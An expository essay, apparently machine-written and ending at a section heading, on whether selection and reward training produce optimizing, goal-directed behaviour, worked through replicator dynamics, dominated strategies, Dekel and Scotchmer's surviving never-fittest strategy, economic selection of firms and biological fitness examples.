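# Do Selection and Training Reliably Produce Optimizing, Goal-Directed Policies?

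## Selection, training and three meanings of optimizing

Evolutionary game theory, which began in biology, studies populations in which the success of a behavior depends on how others behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) starts its history with R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 used such reasoning to explain why so many species have about as many males as females. Richard Lewontin explicitly applied game theory to evolution in 1961, and a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the approach to a wide audience.

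Many economic models assume that people are rational. One evolutionary defence of this assumption is that people who perform a task often, or who copy those who do well at it, should end up behaving as if they were rational, however they actually think. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) set out this defence in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Imitation Dynamics* and then examine whether it holds. A similar argument is common in discussions of machine learning, where people reason that training keeps whatever earns more reward, so a long enough training run should produce an optimizer.

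The inference is safe when each behaviour has a fixed payoff regardless of what others do, because the behaviour with the highest payoff then takes over. It is much less safe when payoffs depend on what others do. In the standard model of selection, a behaviour spreads whenever it does better than the population average, even if it isn't the best one available. In *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1992) built a game in which a strategy survives indefinitely even though it is never the best choice, whatever the population.

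### Strategies, payoffs and best replies

Rock-paper-scissors can illustrate the basic terms. A population is a very large group whose members meet in random pairs and play once. A strategy is a complete rule for acting in the game. A pure strategy always plays the same gesture, while a mixed strategy randomizes, for instance by playing each gesture a third of the time. The payoff (or fitness) is the number that determines how fast a strategy spreads, most simply interpreted as a number of offspring.

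The usual scoring is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Here the scores represent numbers of offspring, which can't be negative, so the table below adds 2 to each. It also includes a fourth gesture, Dud, which earns slightly less than a tie against every gesture.

| Payoff to | against Rock | against Scissors | against Paper | against Dud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Scissors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
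| Paper | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dud | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

A best reply to a population is a strategy with the highest payoff against it. Suppose that 50% of the population plays Rock, 30% Scissors and 20% Paper, and that the payoff is 3 for a win, 2 for a tie and 1 for a loss. Rock's average payoff is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.1, compared with 1.7 for Scissors, 2.2 for Paper and 2 for the population as a whole. Paper is the best reply, although Rock also does better than the population average.

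A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, pure or mixed, earns more against every population. Dud is strictly dominated because the even mix of Rock, Scissors and Paper earns exactly 2 against any opponent, which is more than Dud's 1.9. No single gesture dominates Dud, since each earns only 1 against the gesture that beats it. The definition has to allow mixed strategies to cover cases like this.

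Dekel and Scotchmer call a strategy "never-fittest" if it is not a best reply to any population. Dud is also never-fittest. Against any population, the three ordinary gestures earn an average of 2, so at least one of them earns 2 or more.

Dud's two properties always occur together in finite two-player games. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved that a strategy in such a game is never a best reply exactly when some pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates it. Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, extended the result from finite strategy sets to compact ones. One direction is easy to show, because a strategy that earns less than another against every opponent also earns less against every mix of opponents.

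The other direction takes more work, because "for every population there is a better strategy" seems weaker than "one strategy is better against every population". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* has a short proof. Take a strategy that is never a best reply, and define a new game in which the player's score is the margin by which their chosen strategy beats it, while the opponent tries to make that margin small. Whatever mix the opponent picks, the player has some answer with a positive margin. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in a game of pure conflict like this, the player loses nothing by committing to a mix first. So a single mix has a positive margin whatever the opponent does, and that mix strictly dominates the original strategy.

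With three or more players, the equivalence can fail if players must believe that their opponents choose independently. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), a player called Charles has a strategy that yields a payoff of 2 when his two opponents' choices match in a certain way and 0 otherwise. No strategy dominates it, but it is a best reply only if he believes that their choices are correlated. The problem does not arise in populations that meet in random pairs, because each player has only one opponent.

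Two further terms describe what reasoning players might do. The rationalizable strategies of a two-player game are those left after deleting every strictly dominated strategy, then repeating this in each smaller game until no strictly dominated strategies remain. Dud goes in the first round. Suppose there were also a fifth gesture that earned 5 against Dud and 1.5 against everything else, and that the three ordinary gestures earned 2 against it and Dud earned 1.9. The fifth gesture would survive the first round because it is the best reply to Dud, but it would go in the second, once Dud is gone. Rock, Scissors and Paper all remain, since each is the best reply to one of the others.

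Nash equilibrium is stricter than rationalizability because it requires each player's strategy to be a best reply to the strategies the others actually use. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, giving each gesture a one-third chance. Rock and Scissors are both rationalizable, but Rock against Scissors is not an equilibrium, since the player throwing Scissors would do better with Paper. Pearce points out that rational players need not reach an equilibrium, because each can have a sensible reason for a choice and still be wrong about what the other will do.

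### The replicator dynamics

None of these definitions involves time. The replicator dynamics supply it, as a rule for how the share of each strategy changes. In the version that Dekel and Scotchmer use, time runs in separate generations, offspring inherit their parent's strategy without mutation, and

next share = current share × (payoff ÷ average payoff).

If we leave out Dud and start from the population above, Rock rises from 50% to 50 × 2.1 ÷ 2 = 52.5%, Scissors falls from 30% to 25.5%, and Paper rises from 20% to 22%. Paper, the best reply, grows fastest in proportion to its size, but Rock gains more percentage points because it was already common.

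Mertikopoulos and Viossat work in continuous time, where

rate of change of a share = share × (payoff − average payoff).

A strategy's per-capita growth rate is therefore its payoff minus the average: 0.1 for Rock, −0.3 for Scissors and 0.2 for Paper. After 0.1 units of time, the shares are about 50.5%, 29.1% and 20.4%. Some versions of the equation also divide the right-hand side by the average payoff, which changes how fast the population moves but not the path it follows.

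At any moment the two equations move the population in the same direction, but they can lead to different long-run outcomes. In discrete time, the product of the three shares starts at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, falls to about 0.0295 after one generation, and keeps falling. The three payoffs in this game always add up to 6 and the population average is always 2, so the three growth factors add up to 3. Three numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so the growth factors multiply to less than one unless the gestures all earn the same. The population therefore spirals outward to states in which some gesture is very rare. In continuous time, the three growth rates add up to zero, so the product never changes and the population circles forever on a closed loop. Dekel and Scotchmer acknowledge that their surviving strategy depends on this outward spiral in discrete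 time.

Dud dies out under both equations. The population's average payoff stays above 1.9 as long as anyone plays another gesture, so Dud always earns less than the average. A strategy that is never the fittest can spread only where the average falls below its own payoff.

The replicator equation can also describe imitation, where payoffs need not be offspring. Suppose that people occasionally meet someone at random and copy that person's strategy with a probability proportional to how much better it is doing than their own. The net flow from strategy *j* to strategy *i* is then the product of their shares times the difference between their payoffs. Summing over all *j* gives the share of *i* multiplied by the difference between its payoff and the average, which is the continuous replicator equation. Dekel and Scotchmer wrote in 1992 that the popular reading of replicator dynamics as a learning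 process still lacked a formal basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Karl Schlag with deriving the dynamics from this copying rule in 1998. Under both copying and inheritance, a strategy whose share is zero stays at zero, however good it would be.

### Policies, rewards and training

In machine learning, a policy is a learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, possibly with some randomness. For example, a program might choose its next gesture based on its opponent's last ten. A reward is a number that scores an action or a whole episode, such as 1 for each win. In training by reward, an algorithm runs the system many times and adjusts the system's internal parameters so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. Reward therefore plays roughly the same role in training as payoff does in selection. But training usually changes one system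 step by step, while selection changes the shares of many competing types, so applying a result from one setting to the other requires an argument.

### Three things "optimizing" can mean

People who say that selection or training produces optimizers may be making any of three claims. Evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the survivors' behaviour is a best reply to the population they live in, regardless of how they come to behave that way. Economists call this "as if" rationality. The survival of a strategy that is never the fittest directly contradicts this claim, because a rational player would not choose such a strategy whatever they believed about the other players.

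A different claim is that the survivors carry a rule that computes best replies. Dekel and Scotchmer consider players who inherit the rule of playing a best reply to last period's population. Players can follow this rule every period and still never play a best reply to the current population. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, if everyone threw Rock last period and everyone follows the rule, everyone throws Paper now, when the best reply is Scissors. Next period they all throw Scissors, when the best reply is Rock, and so on.

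The most ambitious claim is that the surviving system has a goal, meaning an outcome it pursues by different means as circumstances change. In a more specific version, the trained system itself searches over options and scores them against an internal objective. Having a goal does not imply playing best replies either. Someone who wanted to tie would throw Rock in a crowd of Rocks and switch to Paper in a crowd of Papers. This player adapts to pursue a goal but doesn't play the best reply in either crowd.

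Fisher's sex ratio shows best-reply behaviour with no goal behind it. Most male northern elephant seals never mate, yet the species has about as many males as females. Fisher's explanation is that offspring of the rarer sex bring more grandchildren on average, so selection pushes the ratio towards equality. In a population that has reached equality, a mother who bears sons and daughters in equal numbers does as well as any mother could. But a mammal's sex depends on which chromosome the sperm carried, at roughly even odds, and this does not depend on the population's current ratio. If something tilted everyone else's births towards daughters, a mother would gain by having more sons, but she would still have about half of each. Selection might shift the odds over many generations, but the mother has no aim that could make her adjust.

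The same gap exists in training. A program that has only played an opponent who always throws Rock might throw Paper every time and collect full reward. It may have learned to win or only to throw Paper, and its training record would be identical either way. Testing it against an opponent who throws Scissors would show which it had learned. A proof that never-fittest strategies die out applies to behaviour in the population where selection took place, and doesn't establish what the survivors would do against that new opponent.

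### Two ways for a game to repeat

In Dekel and Scotchmer's model of rock-paper-scissors, each player meets one random opponent per generation, plays a single round, and passes its strategy on. A population can play thousands of rounds this way, but game theorists wouldn't call it a repeated game, because no player can respond to what its opponent did earlier, and each pure strategy is still just a gesture.

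In a repeated game, the same players play several rounds and remember the earlier ones. A strategy must specify a move for every possible history, including histories that its own earlier moves rule out. Rock-paper-scissors has three pure strategies when played for one round. Over two rounds, a strategy consists of an opening gesture and a gesture for each of the nine possible pairs of first-round gestures, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pure strategies. Payoffs accumulate over the whole match, so the best gesture for one round may belong to a poor strategy if it changes how the opponent plays afterwards.

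The players who best-reply to last period's population also look at history, but they look at the whole population's past play. Each of their encounters is still a single round between strangers.

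## The case that selection removes non-optimizing behaviour

### Firms that survive as if they maximized profit

Economists applied the argument from selection to firms well before game theorists applied it to strategies. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from a problem with the textbook assumption that firms maximize profit. When the future is uncertain, each action a firm could take has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. One action might have a higher average profit but also a greater chance of ruin. The goal of maximizing profit then doesn't determine which action to choose, because nobody can tell beforehand which one will earn the most.

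Alchian proposed studying how the market selects firms instead of how managers make decisions. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whether their owners calculated, followed habit or got lucky. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though none of the drivers knows. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic will appear there instead, even if no driver changes route.

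Suppose wages rise and every employer, when asked, reports making no change to the workforce. Firms that already used little labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average ratio of labour to capital falls, as the theory of the profit-maximizing firm predicts, even though no firm adjusted anything. Alchian concluded that questionnaires about how managers decide could not refute the theory.

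He also warned against treating survival as proof of skill, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and we can't judge without knowing how many firms started.

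Alchian argued that survival requires positive profits, which go to firms that do better than their actual competitors, even if those competitors are all doing badly. This is a weaker claim than the one people often attribute to him. Suppose the firms in an industry can make a product for 9, 10 or 11 a unit, while a method nobody has tried would cost 7. Competition might leave only the firms with a cost of 9, but it can't select the method that costs 7 until someone uses it. Alchian thought imitation would supply some new methods, partly because people copy imperfectly and occasionally improve on the original by accident. But he doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to the best method. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may never find the top of the mound.

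In a 1953 essay on economic method, Milton Friedman drew the stronger conclusion that economists may assume firms behave as if they maximized their returns. He allowed that the immediate cause of a firm's behaviour could be anything, including habit or chance. But he argued that a firm prospers and gains the resources to expand when its behaviour happens to match what a well-informed maximizer would do, and otherwise loses resources and can continue only with outside money. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), an introduction to a journal issue on the subject, treats this as the extreme form of the selection argument.

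Sidney Winter examined this claim in his Yale dissertation, which led to *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He built simple models of an industry under selection. Winter (2016) recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that these models showed Friedman's conclusion depended on assumptions about several key issues Friedman had not mentioned.

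One condition is that behaviour has to persist. Selection acts on a firm's routines, the rules it follows from one year to the next, and affects single decisions only through them. A firm that sets its price by tossing a coin may hit on the best price and earn enough to expand, but it will toss the coin again next year, so its growth brings the industry no closer to maximizing. Selection can also favour a stable routine that later fails. For example, adding 20% to costs might give the best price in a boom but a poor one in a recession. And as in Alchian's version of the argument, selection can only favour routines that firms already have.

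In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) built a theory on this basis, in which firms have capabilities and decision rules at any given time and search for better ones. In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) returned to the circumstances in which Winter thought selection could favour maximizers, and also questioned what "maximizing" means for a firm.

Later models of competition give further reasons to be cautious about assuming that selection removes non-optimizing behaviour. *Evolutionary Logics* describes work by Carroll and Harrison in which an industry takes a very long time to settle and weaker strategies often persist if they become established early. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, a firm's results depend on skill and on luck that carries over from one period to the next. If extreme luck is common enough, the best results increasingly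 come from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

Friedman compared the assumption of profit maximization to the formula for bodies falling in a vacuum, which works well for a ball dropped from a roof. Winter did not dismiss the assumption as useless, but replied that a good theory should identify the cases in which such an approximation works. For populations of strategies, game theorists have identified many of these cases by proof.

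### What the elimination theorems cover

The relevant theorems concern strictly dominated strategies, which in two-player games are the same as never-fittest strategies. *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2011) brings the main results together. These results all assume continuous time and a starting population in which every pure strategy is present, but they differ in how closely a strategy's growth has to follow its payoff.

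Akin's *Domination or Equilibrium* (1980) covers the replicator dynamics. Nachbar's *"Evolutionary" selection dynamics in games* (1990) covers a much wider class, now called monotonic dynamics, in which the only requirement is that a pure strategy with a higher payoff than another also has a higher growth rate. Standard models of copying belong to this class, as Viossat notes in *Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies* (2015), the published version of his survey.

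We can define the growth rate of a mixed strategy as the weighted average of the growth rates of its parts. In *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*, Samuelson and Zhang (1992) called dynamics aggregate monotonic if a higher payoff always means a higher growth rate, for pure and mixed strategies alike. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) used a weaker condition in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*. Their convex monotonic dynamics require only that a mixed strategy grow faster than any pure strategy that earns less. Viossat added concave monotonic dynamics, in which a pure strategy must grow faster than any mixed strategy that earns less.

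| Result | Dynamics | Strategies that die out |
|---|---|---|
| Akin | replicator | any strategy that a pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates |
| Nachbar | monotonic | pure strategies that another pure strategy strictly dominates |
| Samuelson and Zhang | aggregate monotonic | any strategy that a pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates |
| Hofbauer and Weibull | convex monotonic | pure strategies that a pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates |
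| Viossat | concave monotonic | pure or mixed strategies that a pure strategy strictly dominates |

Samuelson and Zhang's theorem extends the result for the replicator dynamics less than it seems to, because they also showed that in two-player games their dynamics are the replicator dynamics run at a varying speed. Hofbauer and Weibull's theorem applies to more dynamics and still covers every pure strategy that is never the fittest. Nachbar's applies to the widest range of dynamics, but it does not cover Dud, the fourth gesture in Rock-Paper-Scissors, because only a mix of the other gestures dominates it.

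"Convex" and "concave" describe the curve from payoff to growth. Suppose the payoff is food and the growth rate depends on its square root, so each extra unit adds less growth. Strategy T earns 1 in wet years and 9 in dry years, strategy B earns 9 in wet years and 1 in dry years, and strategy M earns 4.5 in both. An even mix of T and B always earns 5, so it strictly dominates M. But if wet and dry years are equally common, the square roots average 2 for T and for B, compared with about 2.12 for M, so M takes over. Viossat proved that this can happen under any rule of this type whose curve is not convex. The theorems hold only if payoffs already measure growth, or if the curve is one where variable earnings don't reduce average growth.

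It may seem odd to speak of a mixed strategy dying out in a population whose members all play pure strategies. In Viossat's definition, it means that the pure strategies in the mix cannot all remain common together. He gives a game with three pure strategies:

| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

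An even mix of strategies 1 and 2 earns 1.5, 1.5 and 0 against the three opponents, while strategy 3 earns 2, 2 and 1. So strategy 3 strictly dominates the mix, although it doesn't dominate either strategy alone. Under the replicator dynamics, the product of the shares of strategies 1 and 2 goes to zero, so they can't both stay common, although either one can take over the whole population.

The theorems also apply repeatedly, following the rounds of deletion that define rationalizability. Once Dud has almost disappeared, the fifth gesture, which beat it, begins to die out too. Under convex monotonic dynamics, a pure strategy can survive in a two-player game only if it is rationalizable. Nachbar showed that the population converges under any dynamics in his class if repeated deletion leaves a single outcome.

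Some versions of the replicator dynamics include random shocks. According to Viossat, Cabrales found conditions under which dominated strategies still die out in one such version, and Mertikopoulos and Moustakas proved that they always die out in another. These guarantees do not extend to every rule that favours successful strategies, and they can fail when strategies missing from the population can enter it or when rare strategies have an advantage.

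### The proof in continuous time

For the replicator dynamics, the proof takes a few lines. A strategy's per-capita growth rate, its payoff minus the population average, is also the rate of change of the natural logarithm of its share. Suppose that strategy *i* earns at least δ more than strategy *j* against every population, where δ is positive. In a finite game, a strict dominator always has such a margin, because we can take the smallest of its margins against the pure strategies. Then

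rate of change of ln(share of *j* ÷ share of *i*) = (payoff of *j* − average) − (payoff of *i* − average) ≤ −δ.

The average cancels, so the behaviour of the rest of the population does not affect this ratio. After time *t*, the ratio of *j* to *i* is at most e^(−δt) times its starting value. The share of *i* cannot exceed 1, so the share of *j* falls towards zero at least that quickly.

A mixed dominator requires one change. No single ratio need fall steadily, since each part of the mix may do worse than *j* for a while. Let *y* be the dominating mix, with weight *y*ᵢ on pure strategy *i*, and follow the quantity

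W = Σ *y*ᵢ ln(share of *i*) − ln(share of *j*).

The weights add up to 1, so the population average again cancels when we take the rate of change of W, leaving the payoff of the mix minus the payoff of *j*. This difference is at least δ, so W grows without limit. The sum in W is never above zero, because the logarithm of a share is never above zero. Therefore ln(share of *j*) must fall without limit, and *j* disappears at least as fast as a constant times e^(−δt).

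Dud can serve as a check, with δ equal to 0.1 because an even mix of the other gestures always earns 0.1 more. If the population starts with 40% Dud, 30% Rock, 20% Scissors and 10% Paper, the geometric mean of the three ordinary shares is about 18.2%, so Dud begins at about 2.2 times that mean. This ratio then shrinks exactly as e^(−0.1t). Three shares that sum to at most 1 have a geometric mean of at most one third, so Dud must be below 0.5% of the population by time 50, even if the shares of Rock, Scissors and Paper rise and fall a great deal in the meantime.

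The proof requires the dominating strategy to be present at the start, including every pure strategy in it if it is mixed. For a mixed strategy, the proof also requires continuous time. With separate generations, W compares average logarithms of payoffs instead of average payoffs, which lets Dekel and Scotchmer's strategy survive.

### Where populations settle

A strategy that is not strictly dominated can still be a bad choice against the current population. To conclude that the surviving strategies are best replies, we need to know where the population ends up.

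A resting point is a population in which each strategy's share stays constant. Under the replicator dynamics, this means that all the strategies present earn the same payoff. A population that plays only Rock is at rest because no other strategy is present to spread. If a few Paper players arrive, they earn about 3 while the average is about 2, so their share grows and the population moves away from Rock.

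This argument works for any resting point that isn't a Nash equilibrium, a state where every strategy in use is a best reply to the population. All strategies present at a resting point earn the same, so if it isn't a Nash equilibrium, some absent strategy must earn more than the average. Payoffs change gradually as the shares change, so that strategy still beats the average by some fixed margin in every population close enough to the resting point. Wherever it has a positive share, that share grows exponentially while the population stays nearby, so the population must eventually leave. A resting point can therefore attract all nearby populations only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

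The converse is false. In continuous time, a Rock-Paper-Scissors population circles its equilibrium without getting closer, and Rock never dies out even though it is a poor reply to the current mix of strategies for part of each circuit. The elimination theorems still apply to a population that never settles, so Dud would vanish from this one. But selection produces best replies at every moment only when the population comes to rest.

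### When selection raises average fitness

Biologists often treat an animal's behaviour as the solution to an optimization problem. Optimal foraging theory, for instance, can predict which prey a bird should take to gain the most energy per hour. Sharp critics of this practice include Pierce and Ollason (1987), who objected in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time* to applying optimization theory to animals' behaviour and bodies in general, not just to foraging. One might hope to justify the practice by proving that selection always increases fitness.

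In the simplest case it does. Suppose that organisms reproduce without sex and that each type has a fixed growth rate, whatever the others do. Under the continuous replicator equation,

rate of change of mean fitness = Σ share × (fitness − mean) × fitness = variance of fitness.

If half the population has a growth rate of 1 and the other half 3, the mean is 2, the variance is 1, and the mean starts to rise at a rate of 1 per unit of time. It keeps rising until only the fitter type is left. In sexual populations that mate at random, mean fitness also never falls under selection, provided that fitness is constant and depends on a single gene.

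The result no longer holds when fitness depends on what others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. In a population with 90% cooperators, cooperators earn 2.7 on average and defectors 4.6, so mean fitness is 2.89. Defection then spreads until everyone defects, and mean fitness drops to 1. Selection has removed cooperation, the dominated strategy, as the theorems predict, and every remaining individual is playing a best reply. A fall in mean fitness is therefore no evidence that individuals fail to optimize, nor would a rise prove that they do.

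Recombination, the reshuffling of genes when organisms reproduce sexually, can also lower mean fitness, even when the fitness of each genotype is fixed. P. A. P. Moran demonstrated this for two genes in *On the nonexistence of adaptive topographies* (1964). Suppose each organism carries one copy of each of two genes. The combinations AB and ab have fitness 1, while Ab and aB have fitness 0.5. If half the population starts as AB and half as ab, half of all random matings pair an AB with an ab. If the genes reshuffle freely, half the offspring of those matings are Ab or aB. These make up a quarter of the next generation, so mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.875. Matings between AB and ab keep producing the less fit combinations even as selection acts against them.

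### A fittest type that cannot breed true

Even where mean fitness reaches its maximum, most individuals may fall well short of the best available type. Suppose a gene has two versions, or alleles, A and a, and each organism inherits one from each parent. Organisms with two copies of A have a fitness of 0.9, those with one of each have a fitness of 1, and those with two copies of a have a fitness of 0.2. Sickle-cell anaemia has this general pattern in places with malaria, because one copy of the sickle-cell allele gives some protection against malaria while two copies cause the disease.

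Let *q* be the share of a among all copies of the gene, and 1 − *q* the share of A. With random mating, an A allele is paired with another A with probability 1 − *q* and with an a otherwise, so its average fitness is 0.9(1 − *q*) + *q*. The average fitness of an a allele is (1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*. The shares stop changing when the two are equal, which gives 0.8*q* = 0.1(1 − *q*), or *q* = 1/9. The a allele spreads when its share is below 1/9, because its average fitness is then higher than A's, and declines when its share is above 1/9.

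| Genotype | Fitness | Share of newborns at *q* = 1/9 |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.9 | 64/81, or 79% |
| Aa | 1 | 16/81, or 20% |
| aa | 0.2 | 1/81, or 1% |

Mean fitness is about 0.911, the highest that any mixture of the two alleles can produce under random mating. Yet only about 20% of individuals have the fittest genotype, Aa. It can't take over because when two Aa parents mate, on average only half of their offspring are Aa, while a quarter are AA and a quarter are aa. These offspring have a mean fitness of 0.775, well below that of the population.

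The elimination theorems still hold here, but for alleles instead of organisms. We can treat A and a as two strategies whose payoff is the fitness of the organism they end up in. At *q* = 1/9 both alleles have the same average payoff and neither could do better, so the population is at a Nash equilibrium between alleles. This does not imply that the organisms are optimal. In an asexual population with the same fitnesses, Aa parents would have only Aa offspring, so the fittest type could replace the others.

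### Whether organisms maximize fitness

The biologist Alan Grafen has defended the view of organisms as fitness maximizers in a series of papers, which he summarized in *The formal Darwinism project in outline* (2014). He connects the Price equation to an optimization problem, but does not claim that mean fitness always rises. The Price equation expresses the change in a gene's frequency in terms of the covariance between carrying the gene and reproducing. In the optimization problem, an organism has a set of feasible behaviours and a quantity to maximize.

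Grafen proves that every organism is doing the best it feasibly can if and only if selection is not expected to change any gene's frequency and no feasible alternative would spread if it appeared. For behaviour that affects relatives, the quantity to maximize is inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related.

The heterozygote example shows how much depends on the second condition. At *q* = 1/9 the gene frequencies do not change, but four-fifths of the organisms are not at the optimum. This doesn't contradict Grafen's theorem if a better alternative is feasible. For example, a duplication might put A and a together on one chromosome, so that organisms with both could breed true. Such a mutation would spread, but until it occurs selection holds the population where it is, and the theorem does not imply that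 it ever will occur.

The philosopher Samir Okasha similarly argues that links between selection and optimality describe what holds when certain conditions are met, but don't establish that selection will bring a population to that state. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), he argues that biologists can usefully treat an organism as an agent with a goal only if it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits contribute to a single overall goal. Genes within the same body can undermine this unity. For example, some alleles in mice get into far more than half of a male's successful sperm and spread even though they harm the animals that carry them. Okasha thinks biologists can keep the language of agents and goals but have to justify it case by case.

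In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) asked what organisms would appear to be maximizing once evolution had run its course. They modelled a population divided into local groups, whose members interact and earn payoffs that affect their survival and reproduction, and looked for traits that no rare mutant could displace. A mutant's success depends on how its whole lineage does over many generations, including how carriers in the same group affect one another. They found no simple goal for individuals that reproduces this measure of success in general.

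They did find such a goal when selection is weak, meaning that differences in payoff have only small effects on reproduction. Individuals then behave as if each were choosing freely and playing a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each one's goal combines its own payoff, the payoff it would get if everyone in the group acted the same way, and how far it gets ahead of its neighbours. The weights depend on how related group members are and how locally they compete. An observer who assumed that these individuals cared only about their own payoffs would think many of them were making mistakes.

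## A strategy that is never the fittest and still survives

The proof that the replicator dynamics remove a strategy dominated only by a mixture of other strategies requires continuous time. In a model with separate generations, Dekel and Scotchmer added a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors that is not a best reply to any population, and proved that from almost every starting point it never dies out.

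### The game

Call the strategies A, B, C and D. B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. Payoffs are numbers of offspring.

| Payoff to | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.1 |
| B | 2.35 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 2.35 | 1 | 0.1 |
| D | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

An even mix of A, B and C earns (1 + 2.35 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 1.117, against any one of the three, while D earns 1.1. Against D, the mix earns 0.1 and D earns nothing. The mix therefore strictly dominates D, so in any population at least one of A, B and C earns more than D. No single one of them dominates D, because each earns nothing against the strategy that beats it, while D earns 1.1 against that strategy.

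D survives because it earns slightly more than a tie, whereas Dud, the fourth gesture in the earlier example, earned less than a tie and was always below the population average. When almost everyone plays A, nearly every encounter is a tie worth 1, so a rare D player does better than average with 1.1. B players earn far more, 2.35, but are too few to raise the average much.

The same holds when two of the three strategies are common. If a share *x* of the population plays A and the rest play B, the average payoff is 1 + 0.35*x*(1 − *x*), which is at most 1.0875, when the two are equally common. So D earns more than the average and spreads whenever it is rare and A, B or C is almost absent.

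The winning payoff of 2.35 has to be above 2.3, because otherwise the even mix would earn at most 1.1 against the first three strategies and D could be a best reply. Keeping the payoff below 2.4 ensures that D beats the average in every population of the kind just described. Dekel and Scotchmer say that this upper limit only simplifies their proof, and that the result still holds at 2.4.

### The outward spiral

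When A, B and C are equally common, the average payoff is about 1.117, and a rare D loses about 1.5% of its share each generation. D survives only if the population moves away from this even state, which I will call the centre, and stays away.

With separate generations, the population does move away from the centre. In the game without D, a small departure grows by about 13% per generation as the population circles. Taylor and Jonker (1978) had already described this kind of overshoot in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. In their version of the game, a win adds one individual, a loss removes one, and a tie carries a small penalty. In continuous time the population spirals in to equal shares, but with separate generations that state is not stable, whatever the size of the penalty. Each generation moves the population a whole step in the direction of the continuous path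 at that point. Since the path curves, a straight step lands outside it, and the errors accumulate.

Here is what happens to a population that starts with 80% A, 15% B, 4% C and 1% D:

| Generation | A | B | C | D | Highest payoff | D's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1.00% | 2.03 (B) | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 20.8% | 77.0% | 1.1% | 1.07% | 1.82 (C) | 1.09 | 1.05 |
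| 6 | 0.04% | 89.2% | 9.4% | 1.29% | 2.19 (C) | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 9 | 0.004% | 32.4% | 66.1% | 1.44% | 1.56 (A) | 1.08 | 1.06 |

D's share rises in each of these nine generations, although some other strategy always earns much more. The best strategy keeps changing. Each one tends to be scarce when it becomes the best, and by the time it is common, another has replaced it as the best reply. Meanwhile, A has fallen to about one player in 25,000, so the population will stay close to the edge for some time, and D gains there.

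### What the proof establishes

In any population that includes D at the start, D's share goes to zero if and only if A, B and C start in exactly equal shares (Dekel and Scotchmer, Proposition 1).

If the three start equal, they earn the same payoff and stay equal. Together they then do as well as the even mix, so D shrinks every generation until it disappears.

For the other direction, suppose D's share goes to zero from an unequal start. The population then behaves more and more like one playing ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which spirals outward until one of the three strategies is almost absent. Because small differences between populations cause only small differences in the next generation, the actual population must also come arbitrarily close to such states, unless it converges to the centre. Near those states, however, D does better than average. Its share rises while the product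 of the other three shares falls, so D's share can't keep shrinking towards zero.

That leaves convergence to the centre. Near the centre, any imbalance between A, B and C grows by a factor of about 1.13 per generation, while D's share shrinks by a factor of about 0.985. Only a population with no imbalance can settle there, and the proof shows that it must have started with none.

Proposition 1 rules out D's disappearance but doesn't establish how common D becomes. The payoffs imply that it can become very common. Suppose half the population plays A and half plays D. Both earn 0.55, so neither displaces the other. B earns 1.225 and multiplies by about 2.2 each generation until it has replaced A, which leaves about half B and half D. Then C replaces B in the same way, and A later replaces C.

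Until A is replaced, C earns only 0.05, and its share shrinks by a factor of 11 each generation. When C later grows, its share increases by a factor of only 2.2 per generation. The wait for each replacement is therefore about three times as long as the one before. For most of this time, about half the population plays a strategy that is never the best choice.

### What changes when players inherit mixtures

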